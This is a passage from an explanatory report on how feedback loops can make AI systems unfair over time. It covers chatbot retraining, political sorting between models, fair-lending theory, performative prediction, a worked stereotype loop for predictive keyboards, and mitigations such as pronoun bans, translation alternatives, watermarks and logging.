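Bias grew faster with a falling share than with reused prompts, but those two conditions differ in two ways. The second and third rows differ only in whether the disadvantaged group shrinks, and bias was no higher when it did. In a version that began with 20% left-leaning prompts, bias ended 1.5 percentage points higher with a falling share than with a constant one, but without margins of error this is weak evidence of an effect.

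The training method also mattered. The researchers tried direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses, and ranked the responses only by writing quality. The right-leaning share fell slightly, from 63.1% to 61.3%, even though the left-leaning group was shrinking.

In a second task, creative-writing prompts fell from 20% of the data to none over five rounds, and the model's preference for non-creative answers rose faster than in the loop that reused its prompts. The original scores were all between 0.4 and 0.6, where 0.5 is neutral. The researchers stretched them to fill the whole scale, which makes the changes look larger than they were.

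Disparate bias fell in the third experiment, which used a different task. The experiment treated school exam questions in mathematics as the advantaged group and olympiad problems as the disadvantaged one, and the share of olympiad problems fell from 40% to 20%. The accuracy gap between easy and hard problems narrowed over the rounds because the models were getting worse at mathematics overall. For example, if a model's accuracy fell from 80% to 60% on easy problems and from 40% to 30% on hard ones, the gap would shrink from 40 points to 30, but the model would serve both groups worse. The two results are compatible because a model can lean further towards one group's content while losing the skills that let it serve that group better.

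Removing hard problems slowed the decline in a model with 1.5 billion parameters but sped it up in one with 7 billion. The researchers suggest that larger models may be more sensitive to shifts in their training data.

Their remedy is a form of rejection sampling, in which a model writes several responses and the developer keeps only the best. For each prompt, the model wrote at least four, and a program scored each one as

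score = 1 × quality + 3 × match.

Each response's score is its quality plus three times its match. Quality measures fluency from 0 to 1, and the match is +1 if the response is similar enough to the human-written original and −1 if it is not. A fluent continuation that strays from the original might score 0.9 − 3 = −2.1, while a clumsy one that stays close might score 0.4 + 3 = 3.4. Every matching response therefore scores higher than every non-matching one, whatever their fluency. The method also generates extra responses to the disadvantaged group's prompts and selects more of them for training.

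Of the five strategies that Wang and colleagues compared, this one reduced preference bias most in the news task. In the creative-writing task, it came second to keeping the data from all earlier rounds, including the original human text. Unlike the robust method, it requires the developer to know which group each prompt comes from. It also requires a human-written answer to compare with, which doesn't exist when someone asks a chatbot for a new story. A developer who has such an answer could train on it directly.

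### Leaving for another model

People who give up on one chatbot may move to another, and their feedback then helps train the new one. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026) studies how this could split users along party lines. In the process it describes, Democrats and Republicans choose different models, each model learns from its own users, and the growing differences between models influence the next round of choices. Both groups still supply training data, but to different models.

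Some evidence supports the first step. The paper draws on a companion experiment in which 1,884 Americans evaluated answers from four AI systems and then chose which one to use. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude. The gap between the parties was 10.3 percentage points in the first task and 19.9 in a later one that paid for accurate answers. Of the participants, 71% returned to a model they had preferred before. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026), people chose between a left-leaning and a right-leaning fact-checking chatbot. The left-leaning one was chosen by 88.8% of liberals, and the right-leaning one by 64.2% of conservatives. Both studies measured which system people picked, not whether they gave up one they already used.

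For the second step, Törnberg and colleagues trained pairs of identical models on simulated feedback based on opinion surveys. One model in each pair learned from a 90% Democratic audience and the other from a 90% Republican audience. The researchers then asked both models 160 new questions on which the parties strongly disagree. The two models chose different answers to 12% of the questions for Mistral 7B, 21% for OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B and 41% for Qwen2.5 1.5B. Some of these differences would occur by chance, but it is unclear how many, because the researchers did not train any pairs on identical audiences for comparison. However, the average difference matched the parties' views in all five runs of all three models, which is unlikely to happen by chance.

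The researchers chose the 90/10 split as a stress test, and it is far more extreme than the sorting in the companion experiment. In a smaller test with one run per condition, they mixed in feedback from the general population. The two models answered 31.9% of questions differently when they had separate audiences, but only 3.8% when both learned from the whole population.

They used these results to set up a simulation with 5,000 users and four models, each with a political position between −1 (left) and 1 (right). Users tend to choose a model close to their own position. Each model then updates by the rule

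new position = old position + η × (audience average − old position) − λ × old position.

Here η is how strongly the model responds to feedback, and λ (lambda) is how strongly the developer pulls it back towards neutral. If the audience's average stays the same, the model settles at η / (η + λ) times that average. With the main settings of η = 0.05 and λ = 0.01, it ends up 83% of the way from neutral to the audience's average. Raising λ to 0.05 reduces that to 50%.

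In the main simulation, small random differences between the models grew into lasting ones. Models that began slightly left or right of the others nearly always kept their place in the order. But the simulated users were very sensitive to politics, near the upper end of what the companion experiment could support. Under other plausible settings, the differences did not grow. Nobody has tested whether people would notice the differences that such training creates and choose models accordingly, so the last step of the loop is still an assumption.

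Pooling everyone's feedback keeps the models from diverging, but it brings back the problem that Hashimoto and colleagues identified. A pooled average gives the larger group more influence, and a minority that disagrees with it may find every model equally unsuitable. Törnberg and colleagues recognise this and argue that someone still has to decide how to represent each group and when to protect minority views. Separate models could serve such a minority better, but with less common ground.

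### Do badly served users leave?

The simulations all depend on people leaving or switching when a system suits them badly. Public surveys show who uses chatbots, but they don't follow individuals to see who quits. In *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults conducted in February 2026, 49% said they use chatbots.

| Group | Share who use chatbots |
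|---|---|
| White | 46% |
| Black | 49% |
| Hispanic | 49% |
| Asian (English speakers only) | 70% |
| Women | 47% |
| Men | 50% |
| Lower income | 41% |
| Upper income | 66% |
| Ages 18–29 | 66% |
| Ages 65 and over | 23% |
| Republicans and those leaning Republican | 49% |
| Democrats and those leaning Democratic | 50% |

Black Americans use chatbots at least as much as White Americans, which suggests that poor handling of African American English has not driven large numbers of them away. About 24% of Black adults and 20% of White adults use chatbots daily, according to NextShark's *Asian Americans more optimistic than pessimistic about AI, survey finds*. Among teenagers in a Pew survey reported by Dataconomy, 68% of Black and Hispanic respondents used chatbots, compared with 58% of White respondents.

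Women's use has also caught up. In 2024, men were 11 percentage points more likely than women to say they had used a chatbot, although Pew worded the question differently then. Men are still more likely to use one every day (27% compared with 20%), so they may supply more of the data.

These figures make a mass departure along racial or gender lines unlikely so far, but they can't rule out the loop. Chatbot use is growing quickly, and the number of users in a group can rise even while many leave, if more newcomers arrive. The survey also didn't ask about dialect. Many Black Americans do not speak African American English, so a loss of its speakers could be too small to show up in the total for Black Americans.

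The widest gaps in chatbot use are by age and income, and they probably reflect people who never started using chatbots. In Hashimoto and colleagues' formula, that means fewer newcomers rather than lower retention, but the effect on the data is similar. Americans aged 65 or over are about a third as likely to use a chatbot as those under 30, so a developer who trains on users' conversations will collect correspondingly less text from older people, even if no user leaves.

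Six in ten non-users gave lack of interest as a major reason for not using chatbots, followed by concerns about privacy and accuracy. None of the five reasons the survey offered was that chatbots don't suit people like the respondent. About seven in ten non-users said they were unlikely to start within a year, so the gaps may not close soon.

Politics has little to do with whether Americans use chatbots at all. In late 2025, 27.8% of Democrats and 22.5% of Republicans used AI at work at least weekly, but Bloom and Makridis (2026) found that the gap disappeared once they accounted for education, industry and occupation. Grok and Claude, the chatbots that attracted different parties in the companion experiment, also have few users. According to Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026), 8% of adults use Grok and 6% use Claude, compared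 with 44% for ChatGPT. For now, sorting between the two could directly affect only a small part of the public.

Instead of leaving, badly served users can change how they write. A speaker of African American English who gets better answers in standard English may switch to it whenever they use the chatbot. They would still count as a user in surveys, perhaps a satisfied one, but the developer would collect no more of their dialect than if they had left. The update formula counts people, so it would not capture this loss. Detecting it would require tracking the dialect users write in, as well as how many stay.

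## Can a system that is fair today become unfair later?

A system can pass a fairness test when it is released and fail the same test a year later, even if its developers have changed nothing. Its output affects people, and those people supply the data for the next test and the next model. For example, users whom the system serves badly may stop using it. Most of the general theory comes from research on lending, because a loan's effect on the borrower can be measured by their credit score.

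### Fair loans that lower credit scores

Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, studied a bank that lends to applicants above a certain credit score. In their simulations, a borrower who repays gains 75 points and one who defaults loses 150. If p is the probability of repaying, the expected change in the borrower's score is

75 × p − 150 × (1 − p),

which is positive when p is above two-thirds. The bank's own break-even point is higher. If a default costs it four times as much as a repaid loan earns, it makes a profit only when p is above 80%. A bank that cares only about profit therefore gives loans that help borrowers on average, and it refuses some people whom a loan would also have helped.

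Demographic parity requires the bank to approve the same share of applicants in both groups, so the bank usually has to lower its threshold for the group with lower scores. This can raise the group's average score, but lowering the threshold too far reduces it. In an invented example, 20 of the group's 100 applicants have a 90% chance of repaying, 20 have a 70% chance and 60 have a 40% chance. Lending to the first 20 raises the group's average score by 10.5 points, and lending to the next 20 as well brings the gain to 12. But if parity requires 70 loans, 30 of them go to people with a 40% chance of repaying, who lose 60 points each on average. The group's average score then ends up 6 points lower than before any loans were made.

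Liu and colleagues found this pattern when they simulated lending to Black and White Americans, using a sample of 301,536 credit scores from 2003. When a default cost the bank four times the profit on a good loan, demographic parity lowered the average score of Black applicants. Maximizing profit alone did not lower it, and neither did equal opportunity, which requires the bank to approve the same share of those who would repay in each group. When a default cost ten times the profit, the bank was so cautious with everyone that even demographic parity did no harm.

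Equal opportunity is not always the safer rule. Liu and colleagues prove that it can also lead to harmful loans, and can even make the bank lend less to the disadvantaged group than it would if it sought only profit. They also show that fairness rules are more likely to help if the bank underestimates how well a group repays, since a profit-seeking bank would then lend that group too little.

Their model covers a single round, and people who are refused a loan keep their old score. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) uses a similar model to look for the opposite effect, in which a fairer rule costs the bank money at first but leaves both sides better off once borrowers return. Lending to an applicant at the break-even point costs the bank nothing on average, and if that applicant repays, the bank gets back a more reliable customer. Under certain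 conditions, a bank that gives fairness little or no weight therefore does worse than it could by giving it more.

The result is clearest when fairness means helping the worst-off group, because that never reduces anyone's chance of a loan. If fairness means narrowing the gap between groups, the bank may also refuse more people from the better-off group, and its gains on one group have to outweigh its losses on the other.

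However, Valdrighi and colleagues warn that the bank's loss can fall while its applicants' creditworthiness gets worse. If the bank judges itself by the accuracy of its decisions, its results can improve because some borrowers default and become so clearly unqualified that they are easy to classify.

*Simulating Eutopia* (Palit, Das and colleagues, 2026) simulates a lender over many rounds, with applicants who apply less often after repeated refusals. A lender trained for equal opportunity met that standard early, after which the standard no longer affected its decisions and it behaved like a lender that sought only profit. Between 15% and 26% of each group never received a loan, and women gradually stopped applying. A lender trained to narrow the wealth gap between the groups served nearly everyone and kept about two-thirds of the maximum profit. These figures depend on how the researchers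 programmed applicants to react to refusals, but they show that meeting a fairness standard need not stop a participation loop.

### Predictions that change what they predict

A bank that considers an applicant risky may charge a high interest rate, which makes a default more likely. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is about. They developed a general theory of what happens when developers keep retraining a model on data it has influenced.

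Their simplest example is a biased coin. In a slightly simplified version, the coin has a built-in lean towards heads of μ (mu), measured in percentage points above 50%. A forecaster publishes an estimate of the lean, and the estimate itself adds a fraction ε (epsilon) of its value to the true lean. If the forecaster then adopts the lean seen in the latest tosses,

next estimate = μ + ε × current estimate.

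With μ = 20 points and ε = 0.2, a forecaster who starts at zero moves to 20, then 24, then 24.8, and settles at μ / (1 − ε) = 25. That forecast is correct, so retraining no longer changes it. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable, meaning it is a fixed point of the feedback loop.

A forecaster who accounted for the forecast's influence on the coin could achieve a smaller error than the stable forecast does by choosing μ / (1 − 2ε), or 33.3 points. The true lean would then be only 26.7 points, but a coin with a stronger lean is easier to predict, which reduces the error by more than the exaggerated forecast adds. Similarly, a developer who chose a keyboard solely for its accuracy after release might end up with one that makes its users more predictable.

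Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining settles if a small change in the model has only a limited effect on the data, along with some technical conditions. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, studied what happens when the effect is large. He assumes that part of the outcome, the "stable signal", does not depend on the model. In the basic case,

next model = stable signal + gain × current model.

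This is the coin formula with the loop gain in place of ε. Each round multiplies the distance from the fixed point by the gain. A gain of 0.5 halves the distance every round, while a gain of 0.9 takes about 22 rounds to remove 90% of it. Hardt shows that even with a gain above one, developers can make the loop settle by shrinking or rescaling the model's predictions each round. The adjusted predictions preserve the order of the alternatives but not their true values.

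The same equation describes a language model trained on a mixture of its own output and fresh human text. If a tenth of the mixture is fresh human text, the gain is 0.9, and the model eventually matches the human text regardless of how the model started.

A stable signal can be unfair. In one of Hardt's examples, the signal is a video's quality, which a platform would want to recover from data that its own recommendations have distorted. When people write with a keyboard's suggestions, the stable signal includes their own stereotypes, so a loop that reliably returns to the signal also returns to those stereotypes.

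Feedback can also work against a prediction. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) contrasts two hospital models. If a model predicts that a patient will die, doctors may withdraw treatment, and the patient dies. If a model predicts that a patient will soon be back in hospital, staff may arrange extra care that prevents it. In the second case the gain is negative, so the loop tends to overshoot its fixed point, first on one side and then the other. A keyboard would have a negative gain if its users reacted to suggestions of male doctors by writing about more female ones.

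### Fairness scores that change after release

A model's fairness score can change even if the developer never retrains it. *Fair When Trained, Unfair When Deployed* (Mishler and Dalmasso, 2022) gives an example in which a model predicts which loan applicants will become homeowners. Among low-income applicants, 30% become homeowners without a loan and 81% do with one. At first, lenders approve 30% of low-income applicants in both groups, and the model's prediction that these applicants will not own a home is right 55% of the time. Suppose lenders then decide to help one group by approving 80% of its low-income applicants. By the same figures, the prediction is now right for only 29% of that group's low-income applicants, but still right for 55% of the other group's.

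The model was equally reliable for both groups when it was trained, but it no longer is, because lenders acted to help people it had predicted would fail. Mishler and Dalmasso argue that a fairness test should instead use the outcome each person would have had without the loan, since the lenders' decisions do not affect that outcome. It is harder to measure, however, because nobody can observe it for people who got a loan.

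Demographic parity does not change in their example, because it depends only on the model's predictions and the applicants are the same people as before. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) reaches the opposite result when a condition becomes more common in one group. Suppose a hospital's model flags 80% of patients who have a disease and 10% of those who don't, in both groups. If 20% of each group has the disease, the model flags 24% of each. If the disease then spreads to 40% of one group, the model flags 38% of that group. Its error rates are still equal across the groups, but it no longer satisfies demographic parity.

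Developers therefore need some idea of what is likely to change before they choose a measure to monitor. For a keyboard, the results of testing its suggestions on a fixed list of sentences will stay the same until the model changes, while the results of testing the finished text can change whenever writers do.

### From loans to text

Performative prediction applies even more directly to keyboards than to bank lending, because a suggested word is a prediction of what the writer will type next, and showing it makes the writer more likely to type it. As in lending, a rule about a system's output does not determine what happens once people respond to that output, as writers' unequal acceptance of suggestions has already shown.

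The harm that Liu and colleagues found has no demonstrated counterpart in writing. A loan does harm when the borrower defaults. When Baumler and Daumé's participants saw suggestions that challenged a stereotype, many overrode them, but the suggestions did not make the stories more stereotyped. Unwelcome suggestions could still do damage in the longer run if they led people to switch the feature off. Liu and colleagues' example of advertising is closer to this, since people who see an advertisement for something that does not interest them may become less interested in it. Advertisers who avoid this risk by targeting only the most interested people can leave whole groups behind. Liu and colleagues mention computer advertisements of the 1980s, which were aimed at men and arguably contributed to today's gender gap in computing.

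A bank also learns whether each borrower repaid, so it can check its predictions. An invented doctor has no true gender to check against, so measures based on error rates work for biographies of real people but not for fiction. In another respect, a keyboard's developer can know more than a bank, because the keyboard can record every rejected suggestion and what the writer typed instead, while the bank never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid.

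A loan mainly affects the borrower, whose credit score roughly measures the effect. A stereotyped story affects its readers, perhaps many of them and each very slightly. Liu and colleagues suggest that a bank could drop the usual fairness rules and directly maximise the disadvantaged group's expected gain, within a limit on lost profit. This requires a good model of how loans affect people. A similar rule for text would require a model of how stories affect readers, which is much harder to build.

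### Comparing systems over many rounds

Researchers disagree about how to define long-run fairness. *Striking a Balance in Fairness for Dynamic Systems Through Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines it as groups ending up with the same distribution of characteristics such as credit scores. *Designing Long-term Group Fair Policies in Dynamical Systems* (2023) also requires the system to stay fair once it has become fair. Other definitions use the total or average of what each group receives over time.

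An invented example shows how much the choice can matter. Two keyboards each serve a majority and a minority group. With both keyboards, the majority finds 80% of suggestions useful in every round. With keyboard A, the minority finds 40% useful in the first round, then 59%, 69%, 73%, 76% and 77% in later rounds. With keyboard B, the minority's figure starts at 76% and falls to 74%, 72%, 71%, 70% and 69%.

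| Measure for the minority group | Keyboard A | Keyboard B |
|---|---|---|
| Worst of the six rounds | 40% | 69% |
| Average over six rounds | 66% | 72% |
| Fixed point | 78% | 66% |
| Rounds needed to halve a disturbance | 1 | About 3 |

B looks better on the first two measures and A on the other two. The average also depends on how many rounds are counted. If both keyboards continue in the same way (A with a gain of 0.5 and B with 0.8), A's average overtakes B's in the eleventh round.

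The fixed point matters most for a product that will be in use for many years, provided the product reaches it soon enough. But it doesn't account for the experience of people who used keyboard A in the first round, some of whom may have given up on it. The worst round accounts for their experience but not for A's later improvement. Speed of recovery matters if disturbances are common, for example because the developer often releases new versions. But fast recovery has no value by itself, since a loop can return quickly to an unfair state.

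A group's average over time can be calculated from the rate in each period or from the totals. *Adapting Static Fairness to Sequential Decision-Making* (2023) uses the totals, dividing everything a group has received by everything it needed. Suppose a keyboard gives a group useful suggestions in 90 of 100 cases one month and 300 of 1,000 the next. The average of the monthly rates is 60%, but the cumulative rate is 390 out of 1,100, or 35%. The cumulative rate is usually fairer because it gives every case equal weight. But when badly served people leave, the worst months contain the fewest cases and hardly affect the cumulative rate.

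It can be impossible for a system to be fair at every moment. *Remembering to Be Fair* (2023) gives the example of handing out doughnuts to three people. After the first doughnut, one person has more than the others, however fair the plan is. The paper therefore allows fairness to be checked at chosen points, such as after a dozen doughnuts. It also points out that a fair decision can depend on the whole history, since whoever hands out the next doughnut needs to know who has already had one. Similarly, a story about one doctor cannot have equal numbers of female and male doctors. A keyboard could balance its suggestions over a writer's last 20 stories, but only if it kept a record of them.

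### A loop for detectives, presidents and doctors

Baumler and Daumé's co-writing experiment provides enough numbers to model a simple retraining loop. The calculation below is this report's own illustration, and nobody has run such a loop with real writers.

Let x be the share of suggestions that challenge the stereotype, and y the share of characters with a stated gender who do so in the finished stories. For the detective's partner, the straight line that Baumler and Daumé drew between their two conditions becomes

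y = 0.089 + 0.333x.

(The earlier 33.4% differs only because of rounding.) Now suppose each new model learns only from the latest stories and suggests women exactly as often as they appear there. Each round's y then becomes the next round's x. The table shows the share of women in the stories if the first keyboard suggests women and men equally often.

| Character | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Fixed point | Unassisted stories |
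|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detective's partner | 25.5% | 17.4% | 14.6% | 13.7% | 13.3% | 13.4% |
| President | 16.2% | 7.2% | 4.7% | 4.1% | 3.9% | 6.4% |
| Doctor | 28.3% | 21.1% | 18.7% | 17.9% | 17.5% | 13.6% |

For detectives, the fixed point is 0.089 / (1 − 0.333), or 13.3%. The loop gain is the slope, 0.333, so each round removes two-thirds of the remaining distance to the fixed point. After three rounds, about 96% of the original correction is gone. A keyboard that was balanced at release will, a few versions later, suggest women about as often as people write them without any help.

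The low gain that erases the correction also prevents the stereotype from growing without limit. A keyboard that initially suggested only men would lead to stories with 8.9% women, then 11.8%, 12.8% and 13.1%, approaching the same 13.3% from below. This happens because writers add some women whom the keyboard did not suggest, and the next model learns from their stories. The invented keyboard drifted towards suggesting only male doctors because its users left the gender out whenever they rejected a suggestion, so they added no women for the next model to learn from.

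The gains for presidents and doctors are also low, at 0.27 and 0.33. The fixed point is below the unassisted share of women for presidents and above it for doctors, but the counts are too small to tell whether the loop makes presidents more stereotyped and doctors less so. One more female president in the stories written with conforming suggestions would raise the presidents' fixed point from 3.9% to 5.0%. One more female doctor in the unassisted stories would raise the doctors' unassisted share from 13.6% to 17.4%, almost exactly their fixed point.

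The detectives' figures are uncertain too. Given chance variation in the two groups of stories, the 95% range is roughly 0.24 to 0.43 for the gain and 7% to 19% for the fixed point. The close match between 13.3% and 13.4% is therefore partly luck. But the whole range for the gain is far below one, so this loop would settle at any value in that range.

The calculation relies on simplifications. The relationship it treats as a straight line may be curved, people who write for themselves may respond differently from paid participants, and the calculation leaves out characters whose gender the writer never gave.

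Real training data would also include text other than the latest co-written stories. If half of it were unassisted stories, the detectives' gain would fall to about 0.17 and the correction would fade even faster. If developers kept all their old text, the correction would last longer. Suppose the first model learned from a balanced set of stories and each round added an equally large set of new ones. After four rounds, 27% of the detectives in the training data would still be women, and after 20 rounds about 19%. This agrees with Hardt's result that the starting point's influence fades more slowly when old data stay in the pool. Keeping old data would also make the influence of a biased starting point last longer.

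Hardt shows that, in the simplest case, developers can estimate the loop's gain from three consecutive versions. If the shares are 50%, 25.5% and 17.4%, the first change is 24.5 points and the second is 8.1, so the estimated gain is 8.1 / 24.5, or 0.33. In practice, other changes between versions would make the estimate less reliable.

### What it would take for the loop to run away

The calculation also assumes that writers' own habits never change. Carry-over would raise the gain. Let c be the fraction of a change in one round's stories that reappears in the next round through people's habits, in addition to the effect of the new suggestions. For detectives,

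next share = 0.089 + 0.333 × current share + c × (current share − 0.133).

The total gain is now 0.333 + c. With c = 0.3, the loop still settles at 13.3%, but from a balanced start it takes five rounds instead of two to get within about four percentage points of that figure. The loop runs away only if c is above about 0.67, which would make carry-over about twice as strong as the effect of the on-screen suggestions. Experiments on attitudes give little reason to expect this, though nobody has measured c for stereotypes in writing.

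If habits carried over strongly enough to make a stereotype keep growing, they would also be strong enough to preserve a correction. With a total gain above one, the share of women would keep rising from any starting point above 13.3% and keep falling from any below it, until the straight line no longer applied.

The other possibility is amplification in training. If the new model multiplied every departure from the fixed point by more than three, the total gain would exceed one (3 × 0.333 = 1). Milder exaggeration moves the fixed point but does not make the loop run away. For example, if the keyboard sampled its suggestions at a temperature of 0.8, women would make up 11% of the detectives in the stories and 7% of those in the suggestions once the loop settled.

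In an extreme case, a keyboard would always suggest the more common gender. After a balanced first round, 25.5% of the detectives in the stories would be women, so the next model would suggest only men. The share of women would then fall to 8.9% and stay there. It would not fall further because writers would keep adding a few women of their own.

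## What can interrupt the loop, and how would one check?

Developers can try to stop a stereotype before the writer sees it or before the finished text reaches the next model, or they can change who supplies the text. Researchers have mostly tested each measure only on the step it targets, so a good result does not show that the measure weakens the whole loop.

### Withholding words and offering alternatives

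In January 2018, a Google researcher noticed that Smart Compose, a Gmail feature that completes sentences, treated an investor as a man. A team of about 15 people tried several workarounds, but none proved free of bias or worthwhile, according to Global News' *Google blocks gendered pronouns like ‘her’ or ‘him’*. The team therefore blocked all gendered pronouns. Google told Mashable the ban was already in place when Smart Compose launched in May 2018.

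The ban caused users little inconvenience, since it affected fewer than 1% of suggestions. But it covered only pronouns, and at the time Google's and Apple's keyboards still suggested "policeman" when users typed "police".

A ban also leaves the writer's own stereotypes in place. In the loop calculated for detectives, a ban would make almost no difference in the long run, because that loop settles close to what people write unaided. It would help more against a keyboard that always suggested the more common gender.

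When the original text leaves gender open, translation software can pick one gender or offer both. Google Translate used to translate the Turkish for "he/she is a doctor" as "he is a doctor." Since December 2018, it has offered both feminine and masculine versions of some translations. *Generating Gender Alternatives in Machine Translation* (2024) supports letting users choose because a single default may reflect a stereotype and is wrong for anyone who needs the other form.

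Google's first method produced the masculine and feminine versions separately and missed up to 40% of eligible requests, because the versions often differed in more than gender. *A Scalable Approach to Reducing Gender Bias in Google Translate* (Johnson, 2020) describes a better method, which translates once and checks whether the result specifies a gender that the original did not. If so, a second model rewrites the sentence with the other gender, and a final check confirms that nothing else has changed. For Hungarian, Finnish and Persian, this cut unsupported choices of gender by at least 90%. The feature still does not work with every translation option, according to Google's help page.

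Johnson's figures describe what the software shows, but people may still pick the stereotyped version, as Baumler and Daumé expect writers to do when they see "he" and "she" side by side.

### Jennifer and John

An assistant can also steer the writer away from a stereotype. Liu, Lee and Bai (2026) tested this with 672 people in the United States in *Writing with AI Can Reduce Gender Bias in Hiring Evaluations*, the salary experiment that the University of Chicago summarised.

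Participants read two closely matched résumés for a financial analyst job, one from "Jennifer" and one from "John". They then wrote about 150 words on each candidate from memory. Pressing the tab key showed them short phrases suggested by GPT-4o. Participants had to look at suggestions at least eight times but did not have to accept any.

The phrases for John were always neutral. For Jennifer, one group saw neutral phrases, such as "made organized reports". Another saw phrases about warmth, such as "warm and friendly", which fit the stereotype of women. The last group saw phrases about competence, such as "courageous and decisive", which challenge that stereotype. The phrases also matched the tone of the sentence, so someone criticising Jennifer might see "takes charge too much".

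On average, participants accepted about three-quarters of the suggestions, which supplied roughly 40% of their words. Unlike in Baumler and Daumé's stories, acceptance did not differ significantly between suggestions that fitted the stereotype and those that challenged it. This may be because an evaluator can call Jennifer both friendly and analytical, whereas a writer who has pictured a male detective must replace him to accept a female one. Suggesting competence phrases rather than neutral ones raised the share of competence-related words in the evaluations of Jennifer by 3 percentage points.

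The effects on participants' decisions were less clear. Each group in the table had about 220 people.

| Outcome | Neutral phrases | Warmth phrases | Competence phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would hire Jennifer | 41.5% | 39.7% | 44.6% |
| Average salary gap in John's favour | $984 | $671 | $356 |
| Number who would enjoy working with Jennifer more | 149 | 158 | 126 |

Liu, Lee and Bai conclude that the competence phrases eliminated the salary gap because the gap was statistically significant in the other two groups but not in this one. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the published averages and test statistics imply that the gap was $628 smaller with competence phrases than with neutral ones, but with a 95% range from about $250 larger to $1,500 smaller. The gap was also smaller with warmth phrases than with neutral ones, the opposite of what one would expect if stereotyped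 wording lowers women's pay.

The differences in hiring were not significant either. More people trusted Jennifer to lead a difficult project after writing with competence phrases than with warmth phrases (98 compared with 75), but there was no reliable difference from neutral phrases. The firmest result was that significantly fewer people said they would enjoy working with Jennifer after writing with competence phrases. Liu, Lee and Bai see this as a possible sign of backlash against women who show traits associated with men.

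The experiment does not show whether the effects last, because participants rated the candidates' traits while their own evaluations were still on the screen. Nobody wrote without suggestions, so it is also unclear whether the neutral phrases changed anything.

### Neutral instructions and warning labels

In *Contaminated Collaboration* (Hossain, Rabbi and colleagues, 2026), 123 students wrote a career plan for a fictional student, whose biography had a male and a female version that differed only in name and pronouns. Forty participants wrote unaided. The rest consulted a chatbot with hidden instructions either to consider only the fictional student's experience and skills or to favour careers that fit gender stereotypes.

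A classifier then counted the sentences that described the person as independent, goal-directed or successful. In the unaided essays, these sentences were 12 percentage points more common for men than for women. The gap was 24 points with the biased chatbot and 3 points with the neutral one.

The larger gap with the biased chatbot is good evidence that a chatbot's stereotypes can pass into people's writing, at least when someone has instructed it to stereotype. It also supports Baumler and Daumé's suspicion that longer suggestions have more influence than single words. The evidence that a neutral chatbot improves on unaided writing is weaker, because each gap comes from only about 40 essays and the difference between 12 and 3 points could easily be due to chance.

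Other tools point out a problem and leave the rewriting to the user. *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (2026) proposes notes that explain why certain wording is prejudiced against disabled people, but leaves the lasting effects on people's writing to future research. Liu, Lee and Bai cite evidence that Microsoft's inclusiveness checker missed common slurs, while Grammarly flagged "cripple", a word that some disabled people have reclaimed. Flagging a specific word may still work better than a general warning that the assistant is biased, which did not protect people in the experiments on opinions.

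### Why a watermark misses a suggested word

If biased suggestions have already entered people's writing, a developer might want to exclude that text from the next model's training data or give it less weight, but would first have to recognise it.

A watermark relies on the many points in a text where either of two words would work equally well, such as "overcast" and "grey". A model normally chooses between them at random. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) explains that a watermarked model instead bases the choice on a secret key and the few preceding words. Anyone with the key can then check whether a passage's word choices match the resulting pattern more often than they would by chance.

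A single word provides almost no evidence of such a pattern. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) tested the published version of Google's method, on which Anthropic's is based, with two open models. When set to raise a false alarm on 1% of unmarked texts, the detector recognised 39% of 200-token passages and 56% to 59% of 400-token passages, although the models had written every word.

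Mixing in human words weakens the signal further. If a fraction f of the tokens carries the mark, the average signal per token falls to f times its full strength. The random noise in that average shrinks only with the square root of the passage's length, so equally reliable detection needs a passage 1/f² times as long. In Baumler and Daumé's experiment, about 45% of the words in the median participant's stories matched a suggestion. Even if all those words had carried the mark, the text would have to be about five times as long as a fully machine-written one to be detected as reliably (1/0.45² = 4.9).

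An ordinary predictive keyboard might leave no watermark. If it just shows the three most likely words, it makes no random choice for the watermarking key to determine. A writer who puts a suggested idea in their own words doesn't copy any watermarked text either.

A text without a watermark may still have been written with a model's help, as *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026) points out. Even a detected watermark reveals little about co-written text. Anthropic says its watermark cannot distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited, and Germani and Spitale (2026) object more generally in *Beyond "AI-Generated" Labels* that watermarks cannot measure how much a model contributed.

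European law has the same gap. Since August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers to mark AI-generated text so that software can detect it. The European Commission's guidelines (2026) apply this requirement to text that mixes human and machine writing, but not to single words. The Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) exempts "very short text" and requires a watermark on free-form text above 200 tokens. At 200 tokens, the detector that Nemecek and colleagues tested missed 61% of passages.

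The code is voluntary, according to the European Commission, but about 190 organisations have signed it, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* warns that very short text, or text mixed into other writing, may carry no detectable mark.

### What a log could add

A program that suggests words can log which ones the writer saw, which they kept, edited or rejected, and what they typed instead. Baumler and Daumé count a word as suggested if the writer taps it or types the same word by hand. A log can capture both, although a writer who types the word may have intended to use it anyway.

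A developer could use the log to correct for unequal acceptance. With the invented acceptance rates used earlier, 100 suggestions each of "he" and "she" result in 90 male doctors and 60 female ones. Dividing each count by its acceptance rate (90 / 0.9 and 60 / 0.6) restores the equal split. But this also overrides writers who rejected "she" because they were writing about a real man.

The main problem is privacy, since people use keyboards for their most personal messages. *Smart Compose* (Wu, 2018) describes how Google's researchers had to develop the feature without access to the emails it learned from. To protect privacy, a phone could report only totals, but these would not show whether a writer rejected a word because it was false or because it was unexpected.

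A log also stays with the company that made it, so another developer who later collects the story from the web will see only the finished text. Logs are therefore most useful to a company that trains on its own users' writing, because they could help it keep text that suggestions had not influenced. Germani and Spitale would prefer writers to disclose how they used AI, but people cannot disclose an influence they did not notice.

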